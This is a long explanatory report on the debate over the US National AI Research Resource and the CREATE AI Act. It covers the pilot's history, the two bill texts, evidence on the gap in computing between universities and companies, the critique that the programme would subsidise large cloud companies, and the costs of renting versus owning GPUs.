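# The National AI Research Resource debate: wider access to computing, or a subsidy to large technology companies

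## What the NAIRR is and what the CREATE AI Act would do

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US programme that connects researchers and educators to computing, data, AI models and training that their own institutions often cannot supply. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that pays for much of the basic research at American universities, launched it as a pilot in January 2024, with other federal agencies and private companies contributing resources. The CREATE AI Act, a bill before both houses of Congress, would establish the programme permanently in law. Supporters see the NAIRR as a way to keep AI research open to universities and small institutions. Critics say much of the benefit would go to the large technology companies that sell or donate the computing.

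### Computing and why universities lack it

Compute is the processing power needed to train, run or study an AI model. Researchers measure it in chips, chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or dollars. Most of the chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw images, but they also suit AI because they do thousands of simple calculations at once. Training a large model takes thousands of connected GPUs working together for weeks.

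A university laboratory can buy its own GPUs, but the cost soon exceeds a research grant. At an illustrative price of $30,000 a chip, a $600,000 grant spent entirely on chips buys 20 of them, and the university must still house, power and cool the machines and pay staff to run them. The laboratory can avoid the building work by renting from a cloud provider, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that leases out computers in its own data centres, but renting is also expensive. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, 1,000 GPUs for 30 days cost about $2.2 million, and the training run may fail. The largest AI companies train on clusters of tens of thousands of chips or more, in data centres with their own large power supplies. Few universities could finance such a site or find the electricity for it.

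Much of the help that reaches universities comes as cloud credits or in-kind contributions rather than cash. Cloud credits are prepaid or donated rights to use a commercial provider's computers. Researchers can usually spend them only with the provider that issued them, and cannot use them to pay a student's salary. In-kind contributions are donations of computing time, model access, software or data.

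Companies produced more than 90 percent of the notable advanced models that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index tracked for 2025, according to Klosowski's *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (2026). This is a rough measure of the gap because it counts finished models and omits the work of university groups that test, explain or repair models built elsewhere. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsors the House bill, worries about that wider body of work too. He told colleagues in June 2026 that advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

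### From a university proposal to a federal pilot

In 2020 Stanford and 21 other research universities called for a "National Research Cloud". Congress took up the idea in the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act set up the Task Force, a federal advisory committee with members from government, universities and industry, to design the resource, but did not create the resource itself. It also defined the resource as a system that gives researchers and students computing alongside data sets, educational tools and user support, and both current bills use that definition. The Task Force reported in January 2023 with a plan that would cost $2.6 billion over six years, and members of Congress introduced the first CREATE AI Act that summer.

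Before Congress acted, President Biden directed NSF to start a pilot in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. NSF launched the pilot in January 2024. Axios (2024) reported that it would run for two years and provide computing power, data, software and training.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the pilot continued. The revocation withdrew an instruction to NSF but did not forbid the work, and NSF had its own budget and legal authority to support research. The new administration also adopted the programme. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the NAIRR a role in building public-private partnerships, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026).

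NSF has moved to continue the pilot's work without waiting for Congress, although FedScoop reported when Obernolte reintroduced the bill in March 2025 that this would take legislation. NSF invited bids for a NAIRR operations centre, which it described as a first step from the pilot to a lasting national programme, and named the winner on 1 September 2026. The San Diego Supercomputer Center, part of the University of California San Diego, will run the centre in partnership with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at the University of Texas at Austin. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the award is $35 million over five years.

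The centre will work with the agencies, universities and companies that supply resources, build a single national portal where researchers can find and request them, and train and support users. It will also take over suitable functions from the pilot, which by NSF's count has supported more than 800 research projects. NSF also wants the centre to work with its regional computing hubs and scientific-data programmes. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of the funding call, states that the $35 million award covers operations, management and coordination but neither direct research nor the purchase of infrastructure. The centre will therefore have $7 million a year for staff and software, and the computing itself will have to come from other sources.

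### The two bill texts

NSF has therefore begun to make the NAIRR permanent without a statute, but it can also end the program at its own discretion. Starting in April 2025, NSF terminated many research grants, and according to Government Executive, some of them dealt with deepfake detection and other AI topics. A law could make the NAIRR mandatory, though the two current texts differ on how binding that requirement would be.

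Republican Senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democratic Senators Martin Heinrich and Cory Booker introduced the Senate bill, S. 4441, on 29 April 2026 (U.S. Congress, *CREATE AI Act*, 2026). The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) is a full replacement for Obernolte's 2025 bill. In both texts, the NAIRR's purposes are to advance AI research, advance other research that uses AI, and build AI skills in the workforce. The House text adds the aim of expanding the country's capacity for AI research. Under either version, the NAIRR would connect users to resources from federal agencies, state governments and nongovernmental bodies, including companies.

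| | Senate bill (S. 4441) | House substitute (H.R. 2385) |
|---|---|---|
| When NSF must establish the NAIRR | Within one year of enactment | Only if NSF's director finds the pilot successful; no deadline |
| Who oversees it | A new Program Management Office inside NSF | NSF's director |
| Who runs it day to day | The office, which may delegate tasks to one or more outside organisations after a competition | An outside "Operating Entity", which the director may choose by competition |
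| Who publishes the annual report | NSF's director | The Operating Entity |
| Sum of money authorised | None | None |

The condition in the House text sets no test of success and no deadline for the director's decision, and it identifies the pilot by the executive order that Trump revoked. NSF already describes the pilot as successful in its announcements, so the present leadership would probably make the finding without much trouble. A later director who disliked the programme could never make the finding, an option the Senate text does not allow.

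Oversight has also changed since 2025. Obernolte's original bill would have written into law a steering committee within the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Nextgov's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025). The 2026 Senate bill provides for an advisory committee instead, and the 2026 House substitute instead has NSF's director coordinate with an existing interagency committee on AI. Unlike the Senate bill, the House text would require NSF to review the NAIRR's resources for concerns about privacy, safety and civil liberties, and would require the Operating Entity to hire staff with expertise in ethics and rights.

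The rules on who may use the NAIRR are close to identical. Researchers, educators and students qualify if they are based in the United States and belong to one of these:

- a university or college
- a nonprofit institution
- a federal agency or a federally funded research centre
- a small business that has received federal funding, for example through the Small Business Innovation Research programme
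- a consortium of such bodies

Large companies are not on the list, though the directors of NSF and the White House science office could jointly admit others. In the small-business clause, both texts set aside the regulation that counts a firm together with the companies that control it. That could let in a start-up whose investors also control other businesses.

The two texts differ on foreign ties. The Senate bill excludes individuals who work for, or act on behalf of, listed foreign governments. The House substitute is broader and says a qualifying institution "may not operate within a foreign country of concern", a category that includes China. Read literally, that might exclude American universities with campuses in China, such as New York University and Duke University, which both have joint ventures there. The substitute does not define "operate", so its effect would depend largely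 on how NSF interpreted the word.

Both the House and Senate versions require a free tier of access and allow NSF to charge fees beyond it. NSF could set different fees for different types of user and keep the proceeds for the programme. The House version would let users pay cost-based charges for resources beyond the free or subsidised tier. Neither version specifies how much computing the free tier must include. Both base its size on expected costs and demand, along with "appropriated funds" in the House text and "available funds" in the Senate text. If funding were low, the free tier could be very small and still comply.

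Neither bill authorises a sum of money. In Congress, an authorisation sets up a programme and often states how much it may receive, while a separate appropriation provides the cash. Appropriators can fund a programme whose authorisation names no figure, but they have no target to meet. By contrast, another bill that the same House committee approved on the same day would authorise $20 million a year for the federal centre that evaluates AI systems. Roll Call reports that Obernolte proposed raising that figure to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. For the NAIRR, the Senate bill would require the new office to develop a budget, and the House substitute would allow other federal agencies to contribute resources or funding "as practicable and appropriate". The bills would establish the NAIRR, but its size would depend on annual spending decisions and donors.

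### Where the bills stand

The Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version of the CREATE AI Act on 31 July 2024, and the House Science Committee followed in September. Axios then described the bill as ready for floor action in both chambers, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without enacting it.

The current House bill has 35 sponsors, 26 of them Democrats. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee adopted the substitute, added an amendment on making the NAIRR's resources interoperable, and approved the bill 29 to 0, according to its record of the session. In early September the bill-tracking service LegiScan listed no later action (*CREATE AI Act of 2025*, 2025). On 17 September Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. There is no sign of a floor vote since then, or of a Senate committee vote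 on S. 4441.

The NAIRR could also become law as part of a larger bill. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a broad AI framework, the Great American AI Act, and section 423 of the draft would put the NAIRR into statute. The draft would also override many state AI laws, an issue that divides Congress. The NAIRR provision passed committee with no opposing votes, but in this bill the two would pass or fail together. The package may already be splitting into separate bills. In July, members introduced its provisions on audits and transparency reports for frontier developers as a separate bill, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

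Congress could also pass the CREATE AI Act as part of the annual defence bill, which is how it established the Task Force in 2021. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for fiscal 2027 by mid-October. Nothing so far suggests that either version includes the CREATE AI Act.

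After the June vote, the office of Rep. Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said it hoped the House would take up the bills before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it under a new number, and the committees would have to start over despite the 29–0 vote. The operations centre does not depend on the bill, and its award would continue for as long as NSF chose to fund it.

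## The case for the NAIRR made by universities and industry

Supporters of the NAIRR point to the gap in computing between companies and universities. The companies that can pay for the most expensive research also choose its questions, and they favour ones that could lead to products. Supporters argue that if the government supplied computing to everyone else, more people could do the research and would study a wider range of problems.

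### The Stanford blueprint and the sponsors' case

The fullest statement of this argument comes from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which began the university campaign of 2020. Ho, King and colleagues (2021) argue in *Building a National AI Research Resource* that companies invest too little in basic research because its benefits often arrive decades later and no single company can capture them. They cite radar, the internet and GPS as products of federal support, and an estimate that 82 percent of the algorithms in use came from government-funded universities and nonprofits. They also appeal to fairness, since without help only large companies and a few elite universities can do the most expensive work.

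Ho and colleagues argue that companies narrow the range of research questions, citing a study that found private AI research less varied than academic research. Their other example is protein folding. In 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that its AlphaFold system could predict the structures of a vast number of proteins. Academics led by a University of Washington group then built an open-source rival, possibly because they feared that DeepMind would keep its system private. The example also counts against their argument, because DeepMind did make AlphaFold widely available and the academics built their rival without a NAIRR.

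The bill's sponsors make a shorter version of the same case. Senator Booker said in April 2026 that the costs of AI research "have pushed too many" of the country's researchers "to the sidelines", according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026). Young emphasized China, to which he said the United States "cannot cede leadership". That emphasis may help win Republican support. When Obernolte and Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced the House bill in 2025, the Computing Research Association warned in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that it faced new challenges under the Trump administration.

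The goals of widening access and competing with China can require different programmes. The Center for Data Innovation's *RFI Response National AI Research Resource* (2021), a think tank's advice to the Task Force, compares a researcher who studies AI for construction with one who studies AI for manufacturing. Both add to knowledge, but builders mostly do not compete in world markets as manufacturers do. A NAIRR designed for competitiveness would therefore favour the manufacturing project, while one designed for access would treat both alike.

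### Evidence that companies have pulled ahead

In 2011, new AI PhDs were about as likely to take jobs in universities as in industry, according to Ho and colleagues. Ten years later, two-thirds went to industry and fewer than a quarter to universities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable models for 2025, and only one came from a university without a company as partner. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95, so outsiders would find those models hard to reproduce even with ample computing.

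Some of the blueprint's comparisons are less reliable. Ho and colleagues compare $973 million of federal spending on non-defence AI research with $80 billion of research and development at five technology companies, but the larger figure covers all the companies' research and development, not just AI. They also cite a list of 15 well-known AI advances between 2012 and 2018. Companies produced 11 of these, including all eight from 2015 onwards. OpenAI drew up the list to show how much computing mattered, so it probably contains more expensive work than a neutral list would.

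*$100K or 100 Days* (2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in several countries. Eighty-five percent had no budget for cloud computing, and 66 percent rated their satisfaction with their clusters at three out of five or lower. A typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). The sample was small and recruited through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so researchers short of GPUs may have been more likely to answer.

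### Demand for the pilot

Researchers applied in large numbers once NSF offered them computing. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* reports that 27 of the projects supported in the first round, in 2024, used NSF-funded machines. By April 2025 the pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects, according to a conference talk by Antypas (2025), *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*. Antypas, who directed the office, also said researchers were using 80 percent of the resources that partners had contributed. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* puts the total after two years at more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students.

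The April 2025 figures suggest that a little under 60 percent of requests had become approved projects. Some of the rest would still have been awaiting a decision, which can take three months. According to slides from the NAIRR Pilot (2025), at least two reviewers read each short proposal, and a committee then matches the successful ones to machines. The committee can give applicants less than they asked for if the reviewers advise it or machine time is short. NSF's headline counts leave out both refusals and these reductions.

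Canada publishes a better measure of unmet demand. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), which runs the country's public research computing, granted on average 31 percent of the GPU time that researchers requested for 2025–26. It granted 84 percent of the time requested on ordinary processors. Applicants who expect a cut may ask for more than they need, but this would not easily explain why the share granted was so much lower for GPUs.

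High demand for the pilot does not mean that it has reached new people. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the universities with the most research activity made up about 71 percent of users of NSF's national computing systems and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Those figures predate the pilot, which has since supported projects in all 50 states, but those projects could still be concentrated at the leading university in each state.

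Approvals are also an imperfect measure of research. NSF says the pilot "validated" the need for a national AI infrastructure, but it counts a project when the project gets access. *After the Award* (2026) points out that a programme may count a credit award as access even if the researcher cannot activate it, or cannot use the account with the necessary data. In one of NSF's examples of completed work, researchers at Cornell University used the pilot to build KnotGym, a simulated environment where AI models try to tie and untie knots, and found that performance fell as the knots became more complex. A company might have had little reason to pay for that study, though Cornell might have found the computing elsewhere.

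### Whether computing is the main shortage

The access argument is weakest where it claims that a shortage of computing changes what researchers do. Researchers also leave universities for higher pay, and projects also fail for lack of people or data. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct evidence, a survey of more than 500 US AI researchers by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Two-thirds of them worked in universities. Asked what had made their most significant project succeed, 90 percent rated specialised knowledge or talent as very or extremely important, while 52 percent gave large amounts of compute the same rating. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy computing.

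Academics in the survey were more likely than industry researchers to say that their computing needs had outgrown their access, but most did not name computing as a major reason they might leave for industry, according to CSET. This counts against using the PhD figures as evidence for the NAIRR. Work by economists, described by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, gives computing a larger role in researchers' moves to industry, because few universities can match the fixed costs of modern AI research. The economists also cite flat academic salaries and rising outside offers. A NAIRR would address computing costs but not pay.

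Most of the CSET responses date from June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT, and large models have become much more central to the field since then. The survey may also understate the shortage, because people without computing learn to choose other questions. One respondent wrote of deliberately picking projects that needed little computing, with "several lifetimes worth of projects" to choose from. That researcher would not report abandoning a project for lack of GPUs, even though the lack had influenced which projects they chose. The finding that 43 percent had never rejected a project for lack of computing is therefore weaker evidence against a shortage than it appears.

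Heavy users of computing were the most worried about future access. Gelles and colleagues warn that these researchers would also be the most motivated to apply for public computing, which could widen the gap between them and other researchers. A few hundred extra GPUs could let researchers who want to study large models run experiments they would otherwise drop. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) finds that institutions with more processing power tend to publish more on large general-purpose models and receive more citations. But rich institutions can also hire the best-known researchers, so processing power may not be the cause.

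Many researchers would rather have money than computing. When asked which forms of government help would be useful, 325 chose grants and 268 chose computing. Grants have since become harder to win. Allen and Taufer report that NSF made about 20 percent fewer new awards in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the share of proposals it funded fell from 26 to 19 percent. A laboratory that loses its grant may have nobody left to use free GPU time. According to Antypas's slides, the pilot's researchers already had funding from federal agencies or foundations, which suggests that the pilot has mostly added computing to groups that could already pay their staff.

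The Center for Data Innovation supports the NAIRR but asked the Task Force for evidence that more computing would produce more research in each place. It contrasted Utah, which had modest academic supercomputers and a strong computing institute, with South Dakota, which had few machines and no institution it could identify as doing high-level research. Computing alone would probably do more in Utah. For places like South Dakota, the Center wanted the Task Force to consider setting conditions first, such as more research funding or a plan to train under-represented groups. Senator Rounds of South Dakota, however, says the bill would let the state's universities "expand their leading role".

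### The backers and their interests

Two letters from 2024 show how broad the coalition is. In September, 14 trade groups, societies and advocacy organisations urged House leaders to pass the bill, in a letter published by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024). In November, 27 companies and other organisations and about 50 universities and university systems wrote to the leaders of both chambers. Signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir. Nineteen of the 27 were contributing resources to the pilot.

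Some of the groups backing the current bills also backed the earlier ones. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), TechNet, the Business Software Alliance and Indiana University are among the backers of the Senate bill. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists ITI, SeedAI and IEEE-USA as endorsers of the House bill. Most of the gains in the table are inferred from what each group does.

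| Backers | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|
| Universities | Computing for staff and students, and federal awards to run parts of the NAIRR |
| Scientific and professional societies, such as the Computing Research Association and IEEE-USA, which represents American engineers | More resources and training for their members |
| SeedAI, which campaigns for wider access to AI | Progress towards its own aim, including access for start-ups |
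| Trade groups, such as ITI and TechNet | Trained recruits for member companies, and a possible market for those that sell computing |
| AI and cloud companies | Future customers, outside research on their products, and possible federal contracts |

Universities have already received some of these gains. The Task Force included Michael Norman of the University of California San Diego and Dan Stanzione, who led the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and their two institutions now run the operations centre. Few American institutions have comparable experience, so the award is not surprising, but the people who shaped the programme had a stake in it. Andrew Moore, then a vice president at Google Cloud, also sat on the Task Force.

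The pilot costs companies little. NSF's list of contributions includes $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft and $30 million in support from the chip designer NVIDIA, most of it time on NVIDIA's own cloud platform. Researchers who learn on a company's tools may keep using them. Smaller partners can also learn about their market. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, reports in *Two Years In* that the number of requests from health researchers "validated our thesis" about demand for such tools.

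The blueprint discloses Stanford's interests. The university lobbied for the law that created the Task Force, and Russell Wald, one of the blueprint's authors, built the coalition that supported it. HAI's co-director Fei-Fei Li, who has campaigned for a national research cloud for more than five years according to Tech Brew (2025), was a member of the Task Force. HAI received money and cloud support from Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others, and Daniel Ho's laboratory had credits from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The blueprint states that no donor took part in the research and that HAI's donors cannot dictate topics or block publication. Its figures can be checked regardless of who paid, but its choice of remedy deserves more scrutiny because Stanford would use the resource and HAI's donors could sell to it.

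### The free-market objection

Free-market critics argue that a federal programme may be unnecessary because cloud providers already offer the services researchers need and could donate credits to them directly. *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, an opinion article in The Hill by the people who wrote the blueprint, responds that companies can steer or veto the research they pay for and will support only a narrow range of research. The article adds that public machines can cost less than rented ones.

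Their main example of what government can do is satellite imagery. The US Geological Survey charged about $600 for an image until 2008, when it made the images free. Researchers then used them to study climate change, poverty and the growth of cities, with estimated benefits of $3 billion to $4 billion a year. The example is stronger support for the NAIRR's plan to share government data than for its plan to share computing. Copying a satellite image costs almost nothing, and any number of people can use it. An hour on a GPU can serve only one project, so someone still has to pay for each hour of free computing and decide who gets it.

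The better answer to the objection is that the pilot puts independent reviewers between the donor and the researcher, which a company's own credit scheme need not do. Left to themselves, donors choose the subjects. Anthropic offered the pilot access to its Claude model for ten researchers working on climate change, and OpenAI reserved most of its credits for work on safety, evaluation and social effects. Despite this review, every provider has a representative on the committee that matches projects to machines. Applicants who request only government resources can ask to be hidden from the companies, which gives some protection to a researcher who wants to criticise a donor's products, but this option depends on the government having enough machines of its own.

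## The argument that the NAIRR would entrench the large cloud companies

In a joint submission to the Task Force on 1 October, AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021) argued that a programme meant to loosen the large technology companies' hold on AI research would end up paying them. Both institutes study the social effects of technology, and AI Now was then part of New York University. They urged the Task Force to recommend against shared computing altogether and to recommend spending the money on other kinds of AI research.

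### The 2021 submission

The institutes attributed AI's advances in the 2010s to powerful computers and huge amounts of web data rather than new ideas. They said that a handful of companies had both because their advertising businesses tracked people online, and that university researchers then turned to AI work that needed those resources and came to depend on the companies for them.

The main argument is that the NAIRR would have to license computing from the large platform companies. The institutes wrote that no institution "meaningfully separate" from these companies could create and maintain enough computing for large-scale AI research in the short or medium term. Public money would then pay for the expansion of private systems, and more researchers would learn to work with the companies' tools. Regulators and the public would find it harder to restrain companies that the national research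 system relied on.

Meredith Whittaker, AI Now's co-founder, called the plan "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" in FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*. She said only the largest companies could pay the hundreds of engineers who keep such systems running, and that this was why the CIA rented computing from Amazon.

Some of the critics' evidence came from supporters. A federal commission on AI and national security, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had recommended partnerships with companies to avoid the start-up costs of a government data centre. John Etchemendy, a director of Stanford HAI, had told *Science* that building a supercomputer centre would be "a huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years.

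The submission made four other points:

- Large models trained on web text repeat its prejudices, and training them uses a great deal of energy. The Task Force should ask whether the public wants such systems before paying for more of them.
- The plan treated AI research as technical work with large computers. Lawyers, historians, anthropologists and community groups also study AI, often with no need for computing.
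- Sharing government data could expose people even after officials had removed names. An ethics review at the point of access would not stop a company from later putting a university's model to another use.
- Talk of a "tech cold war" with China served technology companies and defence contractors, because it made regulation at home look like a gift to a rival.

The institutes wanted NSF to expand its network of AI research institutes, which had received a combined $220 million, and to stop companies from co-funding that network. They also proposed scholarships, fellowships that would place social researchers in federal agencies, and public forums where people harmed by AI could influence its use.

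These proposals would help researchers who need little computing. They would do less for those who want to examine large models, although Whittaker told FedScoop that auditing corporate systems was "just the floor" of what government should do. Some audits need only documents or interviews, but others require running a model many thousands of times.

### The replies from the companies and Stanford

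Andrew Moore of Google Cloud, who sat on the Task Force, answered that no company should be the only provider. He favoured a system like CloudBank, an NSF programme that lets researchers choose among commercial clouds, according to FedScoop's *Big Tech promotes multi-cloud model to democratize access to NAIRR*. IBM also recommended combining several clouds.

Using several providers would prevent a monopoly, but the institutes had objected to dependence on a small group, and three companies can all gain from a programme that sends them customers. Even with a choice of providers at the start, a research group may find it hard to switch later because it has stored its data and written its software for one company's system. Ho and colleagues also note that the government's bargaining power might be strongest if it bought from a single provider.

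Stanford replied that the concentration had already happened. Ho and his co-writers argued in The Hill that failing to build a research cloud "would only further consolidate private sector power in AI". They expected wider access to let more people, including social scientists and humanities scholars, examine and audit AI systems. This is a good argument against doing nothing, but the institutes had proposed spending the money on grants for independent research instead. To answer them, Stanford would have had to show that buying computing from the dominant companies would weaken those companies more than the grants would.

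The blueprint recommends cloud credits at first, because companies already have the machines, and a pilot of publicly owned computing for the longer term. Critics gave their views directly at its feedback workshop in August 2021, which a Data & Society signatory of the submission and someone from AI Now attended. But the blueprint sets no date or trigger for moving from rented to public machines. Each year of credits would give researchers more reason to prefer the commercial systems, and the public pilot would have to compete with services they already knew.

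### What it costs to rent or build

Despite Etchemendy's remark, the blueprint's own estimate was that building a supercomputer would cost less than renting cloud computing. Ho and colleagues compared the five-year cost of Summit, a government supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with that of renting similar GPUs from Amazon. Each option had 27,648 GPUs. Summit cost about $192 million, while Amazon would have cost about $1.44 billion under constant use, or 7.5 times as much.

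Over five years, 27,648 GPUs running without a break supply about 1.21 billion GPU-hours. On that basis, Summit cost about 16 cents per GPU-hour and Amazon about $1.19. The Amazon price includes a 10 percent discount that one university had negotiated. Without it, the Amazon bill would be about $1.6 billion, and the government would need an 88 percent discount to match Summit's cost.

The gap shrinks if demand rises and falls, because a renter can stop paying for idle machines. If peak use lasts 8.4 hours a day, five days a week, as the blueprint assumes, the GPUs work for only a quarter of the week and Amazon costs 2.8 times as much as Summit. A shared national system with a queue of waiting jobs should keep its GPUs busy for much more of the week, so the constant-use figure probably fits the NAIRR better.

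More seriously, the $192 million covers construction, engineering, a maintenance contract and interest, but not the full cost of electricity, buildings and staff, which Amazon's price includes. The blueprint says it may have left out some costs, and elsewhere reports that the Oak Ridge computing facility requested $225 million to operate all its systems in 2021. Adding five years of that sum to Summit's cost brings the total to about $1.32 billion, or $1.09 per GPU-hour, only 9 percent below Amazon's price. This total is an upper bound because the facility also ran other systems and was preparing for Summit's successor.

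Canada's public research computing is a more realistic guide. Compute Canada, which then ran the national system, spent about 125 million Canadian dollars to build four large machines and budgeted 41 million a year to operate its systems. Five years of operation would cost about 1.6 times as much as construction. The table applies that ratio to Summit. The adjustment is rough because Canada's operating budget covered five machines and its hardware was different.

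| Five-year cost of 27,648 GPUs | Constant use | Fluctuating use |
|---|---|---|
| Owning, blueprint's estimate | $192 million | $192 million |
| Owning, with operating costs at Canada's ratio | about $510 million | about $510 million |
| Owning, with Oak Ridge's whole operating request | about $1.32 billion | about $1.32 billion |
| Renting from Amazon | about $1.44 billion | about $540 million |

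At the Canadian ratio, renting costs nearly three times as much as owning if the machines stay busy, and about the same if they sit idle for most of the week. Studies of university machines cited in the blueprint point to a similar advantage for owning. Over five years, Amazon would have cost 2.7 times as much as Purdue University's cluster, Microsoft 3.2 times as much and Google 5.5 times as much. Indiana University put the cost of its supercomputer at $10.1 million, compared with $24.9 million for a three-year reservation with Amazon.

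Compute Canada's own 2016 study found a larger gap, with commercial clouds costing 4 to 10 times as much and long-term storage 40 times as much. One reason it gave, which still applies, is that commercial providers pay for near-constant availability because businesses need it, while researchers can usually tolerate an occasional shutdown in exchange for more computing.

The costs favor using a public system for steady work and renting machines for sudden peaks. They also weaken the institutes' claim that no public alternative was plausible, since the government was already running Summit, the world's fastest computer in 2018. The critics had a better case on ease of use. Ho and colleagues concede that it was unproven whether public machines could match the commercial clouds' software on a national scale, and that a new cluster would take about two years to build after the government chose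 a contractor.

A publicly owned NAIRR would still depend on industries dominated by a few companies. Summit and the Amazon machines in the comparison used the same NVIDIA chip, and according to the blueprint, a large technology company would probably have to build a public cloud under contract. But a university that has bought a chip can use it for years without paying NVIDIA again, while a cloud provider can raise its prices or withdraw a service.

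### Who has supplied the pilot

The pilot differed from what either side had expected. It began with both government machines and donations, and the companies on NSF's list contributed computing rather than charging for it. CSET estimated that Summit alone made up 87.5 percent of the computing capacity of the pilot's initial government-funded systems. That figure excludes company clouds and overstates how much researchers could use, because Summit had other users and was due to close in October 2024. Projects also had to need at least a fifth of Summit, which shut out smaller groups.

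By January 2026, Summit was no longer on the list of available machines. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes government-supported systems with about 3,500 GPUs in total, mostly at university supercomputer centres. Of these, 1,360 were from NVIDIA's H100 generation, and many of the rest were older. The next table compares these machines with the main company contributions in NSF's list.

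| Supplier | Contribution | Conditions or intended use | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and university centres | About 3,500 GPUs | Shared with other research | Available |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits | Preference on the largest machines for teams ready to start | Available |
| NVIDIA | $24 million of cloud computing, within a $30 million package | Comes with NVIDIA's AI software | On pause |
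| Amazon | Credits for at least 20 projects | Amazon's storage, computing and AI services | On pause |
| Google | Licences for its online notebooks, plus data and competition platforms | Work on Google's platforms | Cloud on pause |
| OpenAI | Up to $1.25 million in model access and accounts | Mostly safety, evaluation and social effects; the rest for minority-serving institutions | Available |
| Anthropic | Model access for ten researchers | Climate change | Available |

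The companies' pledges could have been a large share of the pilot's computing, though the units differ too much to calculate an exact split between public and private computing. FedTech (2024) put NVIDIA's first offer at 1,000 node-months, or the use of one server for 1,000 months or many servers for less time. With eight GPUs per server, that is about 5.8 million GPU-hours. Microsoft's $20 million would buy about 6.7 million GPU-hours at $3 each. The 1,360 government H100s could supply about 12 million GPU-hours a year if the pilot had exclusive use of them, but it gets only part of their time.

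Project counts suggest the same. According to Antypas, federal agencies were supporting 266 projects with computing at the end of March 2025 and industry was supporting 172, with some projects in both groups. She called the partnership with companies "VERY advantageous" and said it offered a much richer range of resources than a public system alone. The pilot thus depended on companies less than the institutes had predicted, but more than a programme built around government supercomputers would have.

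Companies that donate computing receive no federal subsidy for it, so their cash gain so far looks small. The 2021 argument is stronger on how researchers' habits and tools could tie them to a company. Researchers must use their allocation within 12 months, after which a group that has built its work around Microsoft's cloud must win another award, pay Microsoft or move elsewhere. Microsoft also gives researchers more reason to stay by offering collaboration with its own scientists and access to more than a thousand models.

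Another weakness of donations is that they can stop. According to the NAIRR Pilot, NVIDIA's, Amazon's and Google's clouds were already paused in September 2025 and were still paused four months later. A company that mainly wanted to make researchers dependent on its cloud would have little reason to stop offering it, so the pauses are some evidence against entrenchment. They also leave researchers with fewer choices, since Microsoft was the only one of the three largest cloud providers still available.

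Smaller suppliers have filled some of the gap. NSF announced that Voltage Park, a cloud company far smaller than Amazon or Microsoft, had promised one million H100-hours, about as much as all the government H100s in the pilot provide in a month. The chips still come from NVIDIA, as do nearly all the GPUs in the government-supported systems, although the pilot also has specialised machines from Intel, Cerebras and others.

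The pilot does not provide enough evidence to tell whether the NAIRR would make the companies harder to regulate. Several of them lobby for the programme, but they would have political influence without it. A fair test would require a case in which officials did not enforce a rule against a company because research depended on it, and the record of donations contains no such case.

### Donations, interoperability and open source in the bills

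The House bill would write the donation model into law. Under the House Science Committee's substitute, NSF's director "shall seek to partner with" companies, universities and nonprofits to give users access to in-kind contributions. The Senate bill would set up a process for accepting such gifts but would not require NSF to look for them. Neither bill authorises a sum of money, so NSF could end up relying on donors under either, though this is more likely under the House version.

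An amendment by Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, addresses the risk that researchers will get stuck on one company's system. The amendment is meant to ensure that NAIRR resources are interoperable, according to her office's *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026). Interoperable systems can exchange data and software, so a researcher can move work between them. The committee adopted the amendment by voice vote at its June session.

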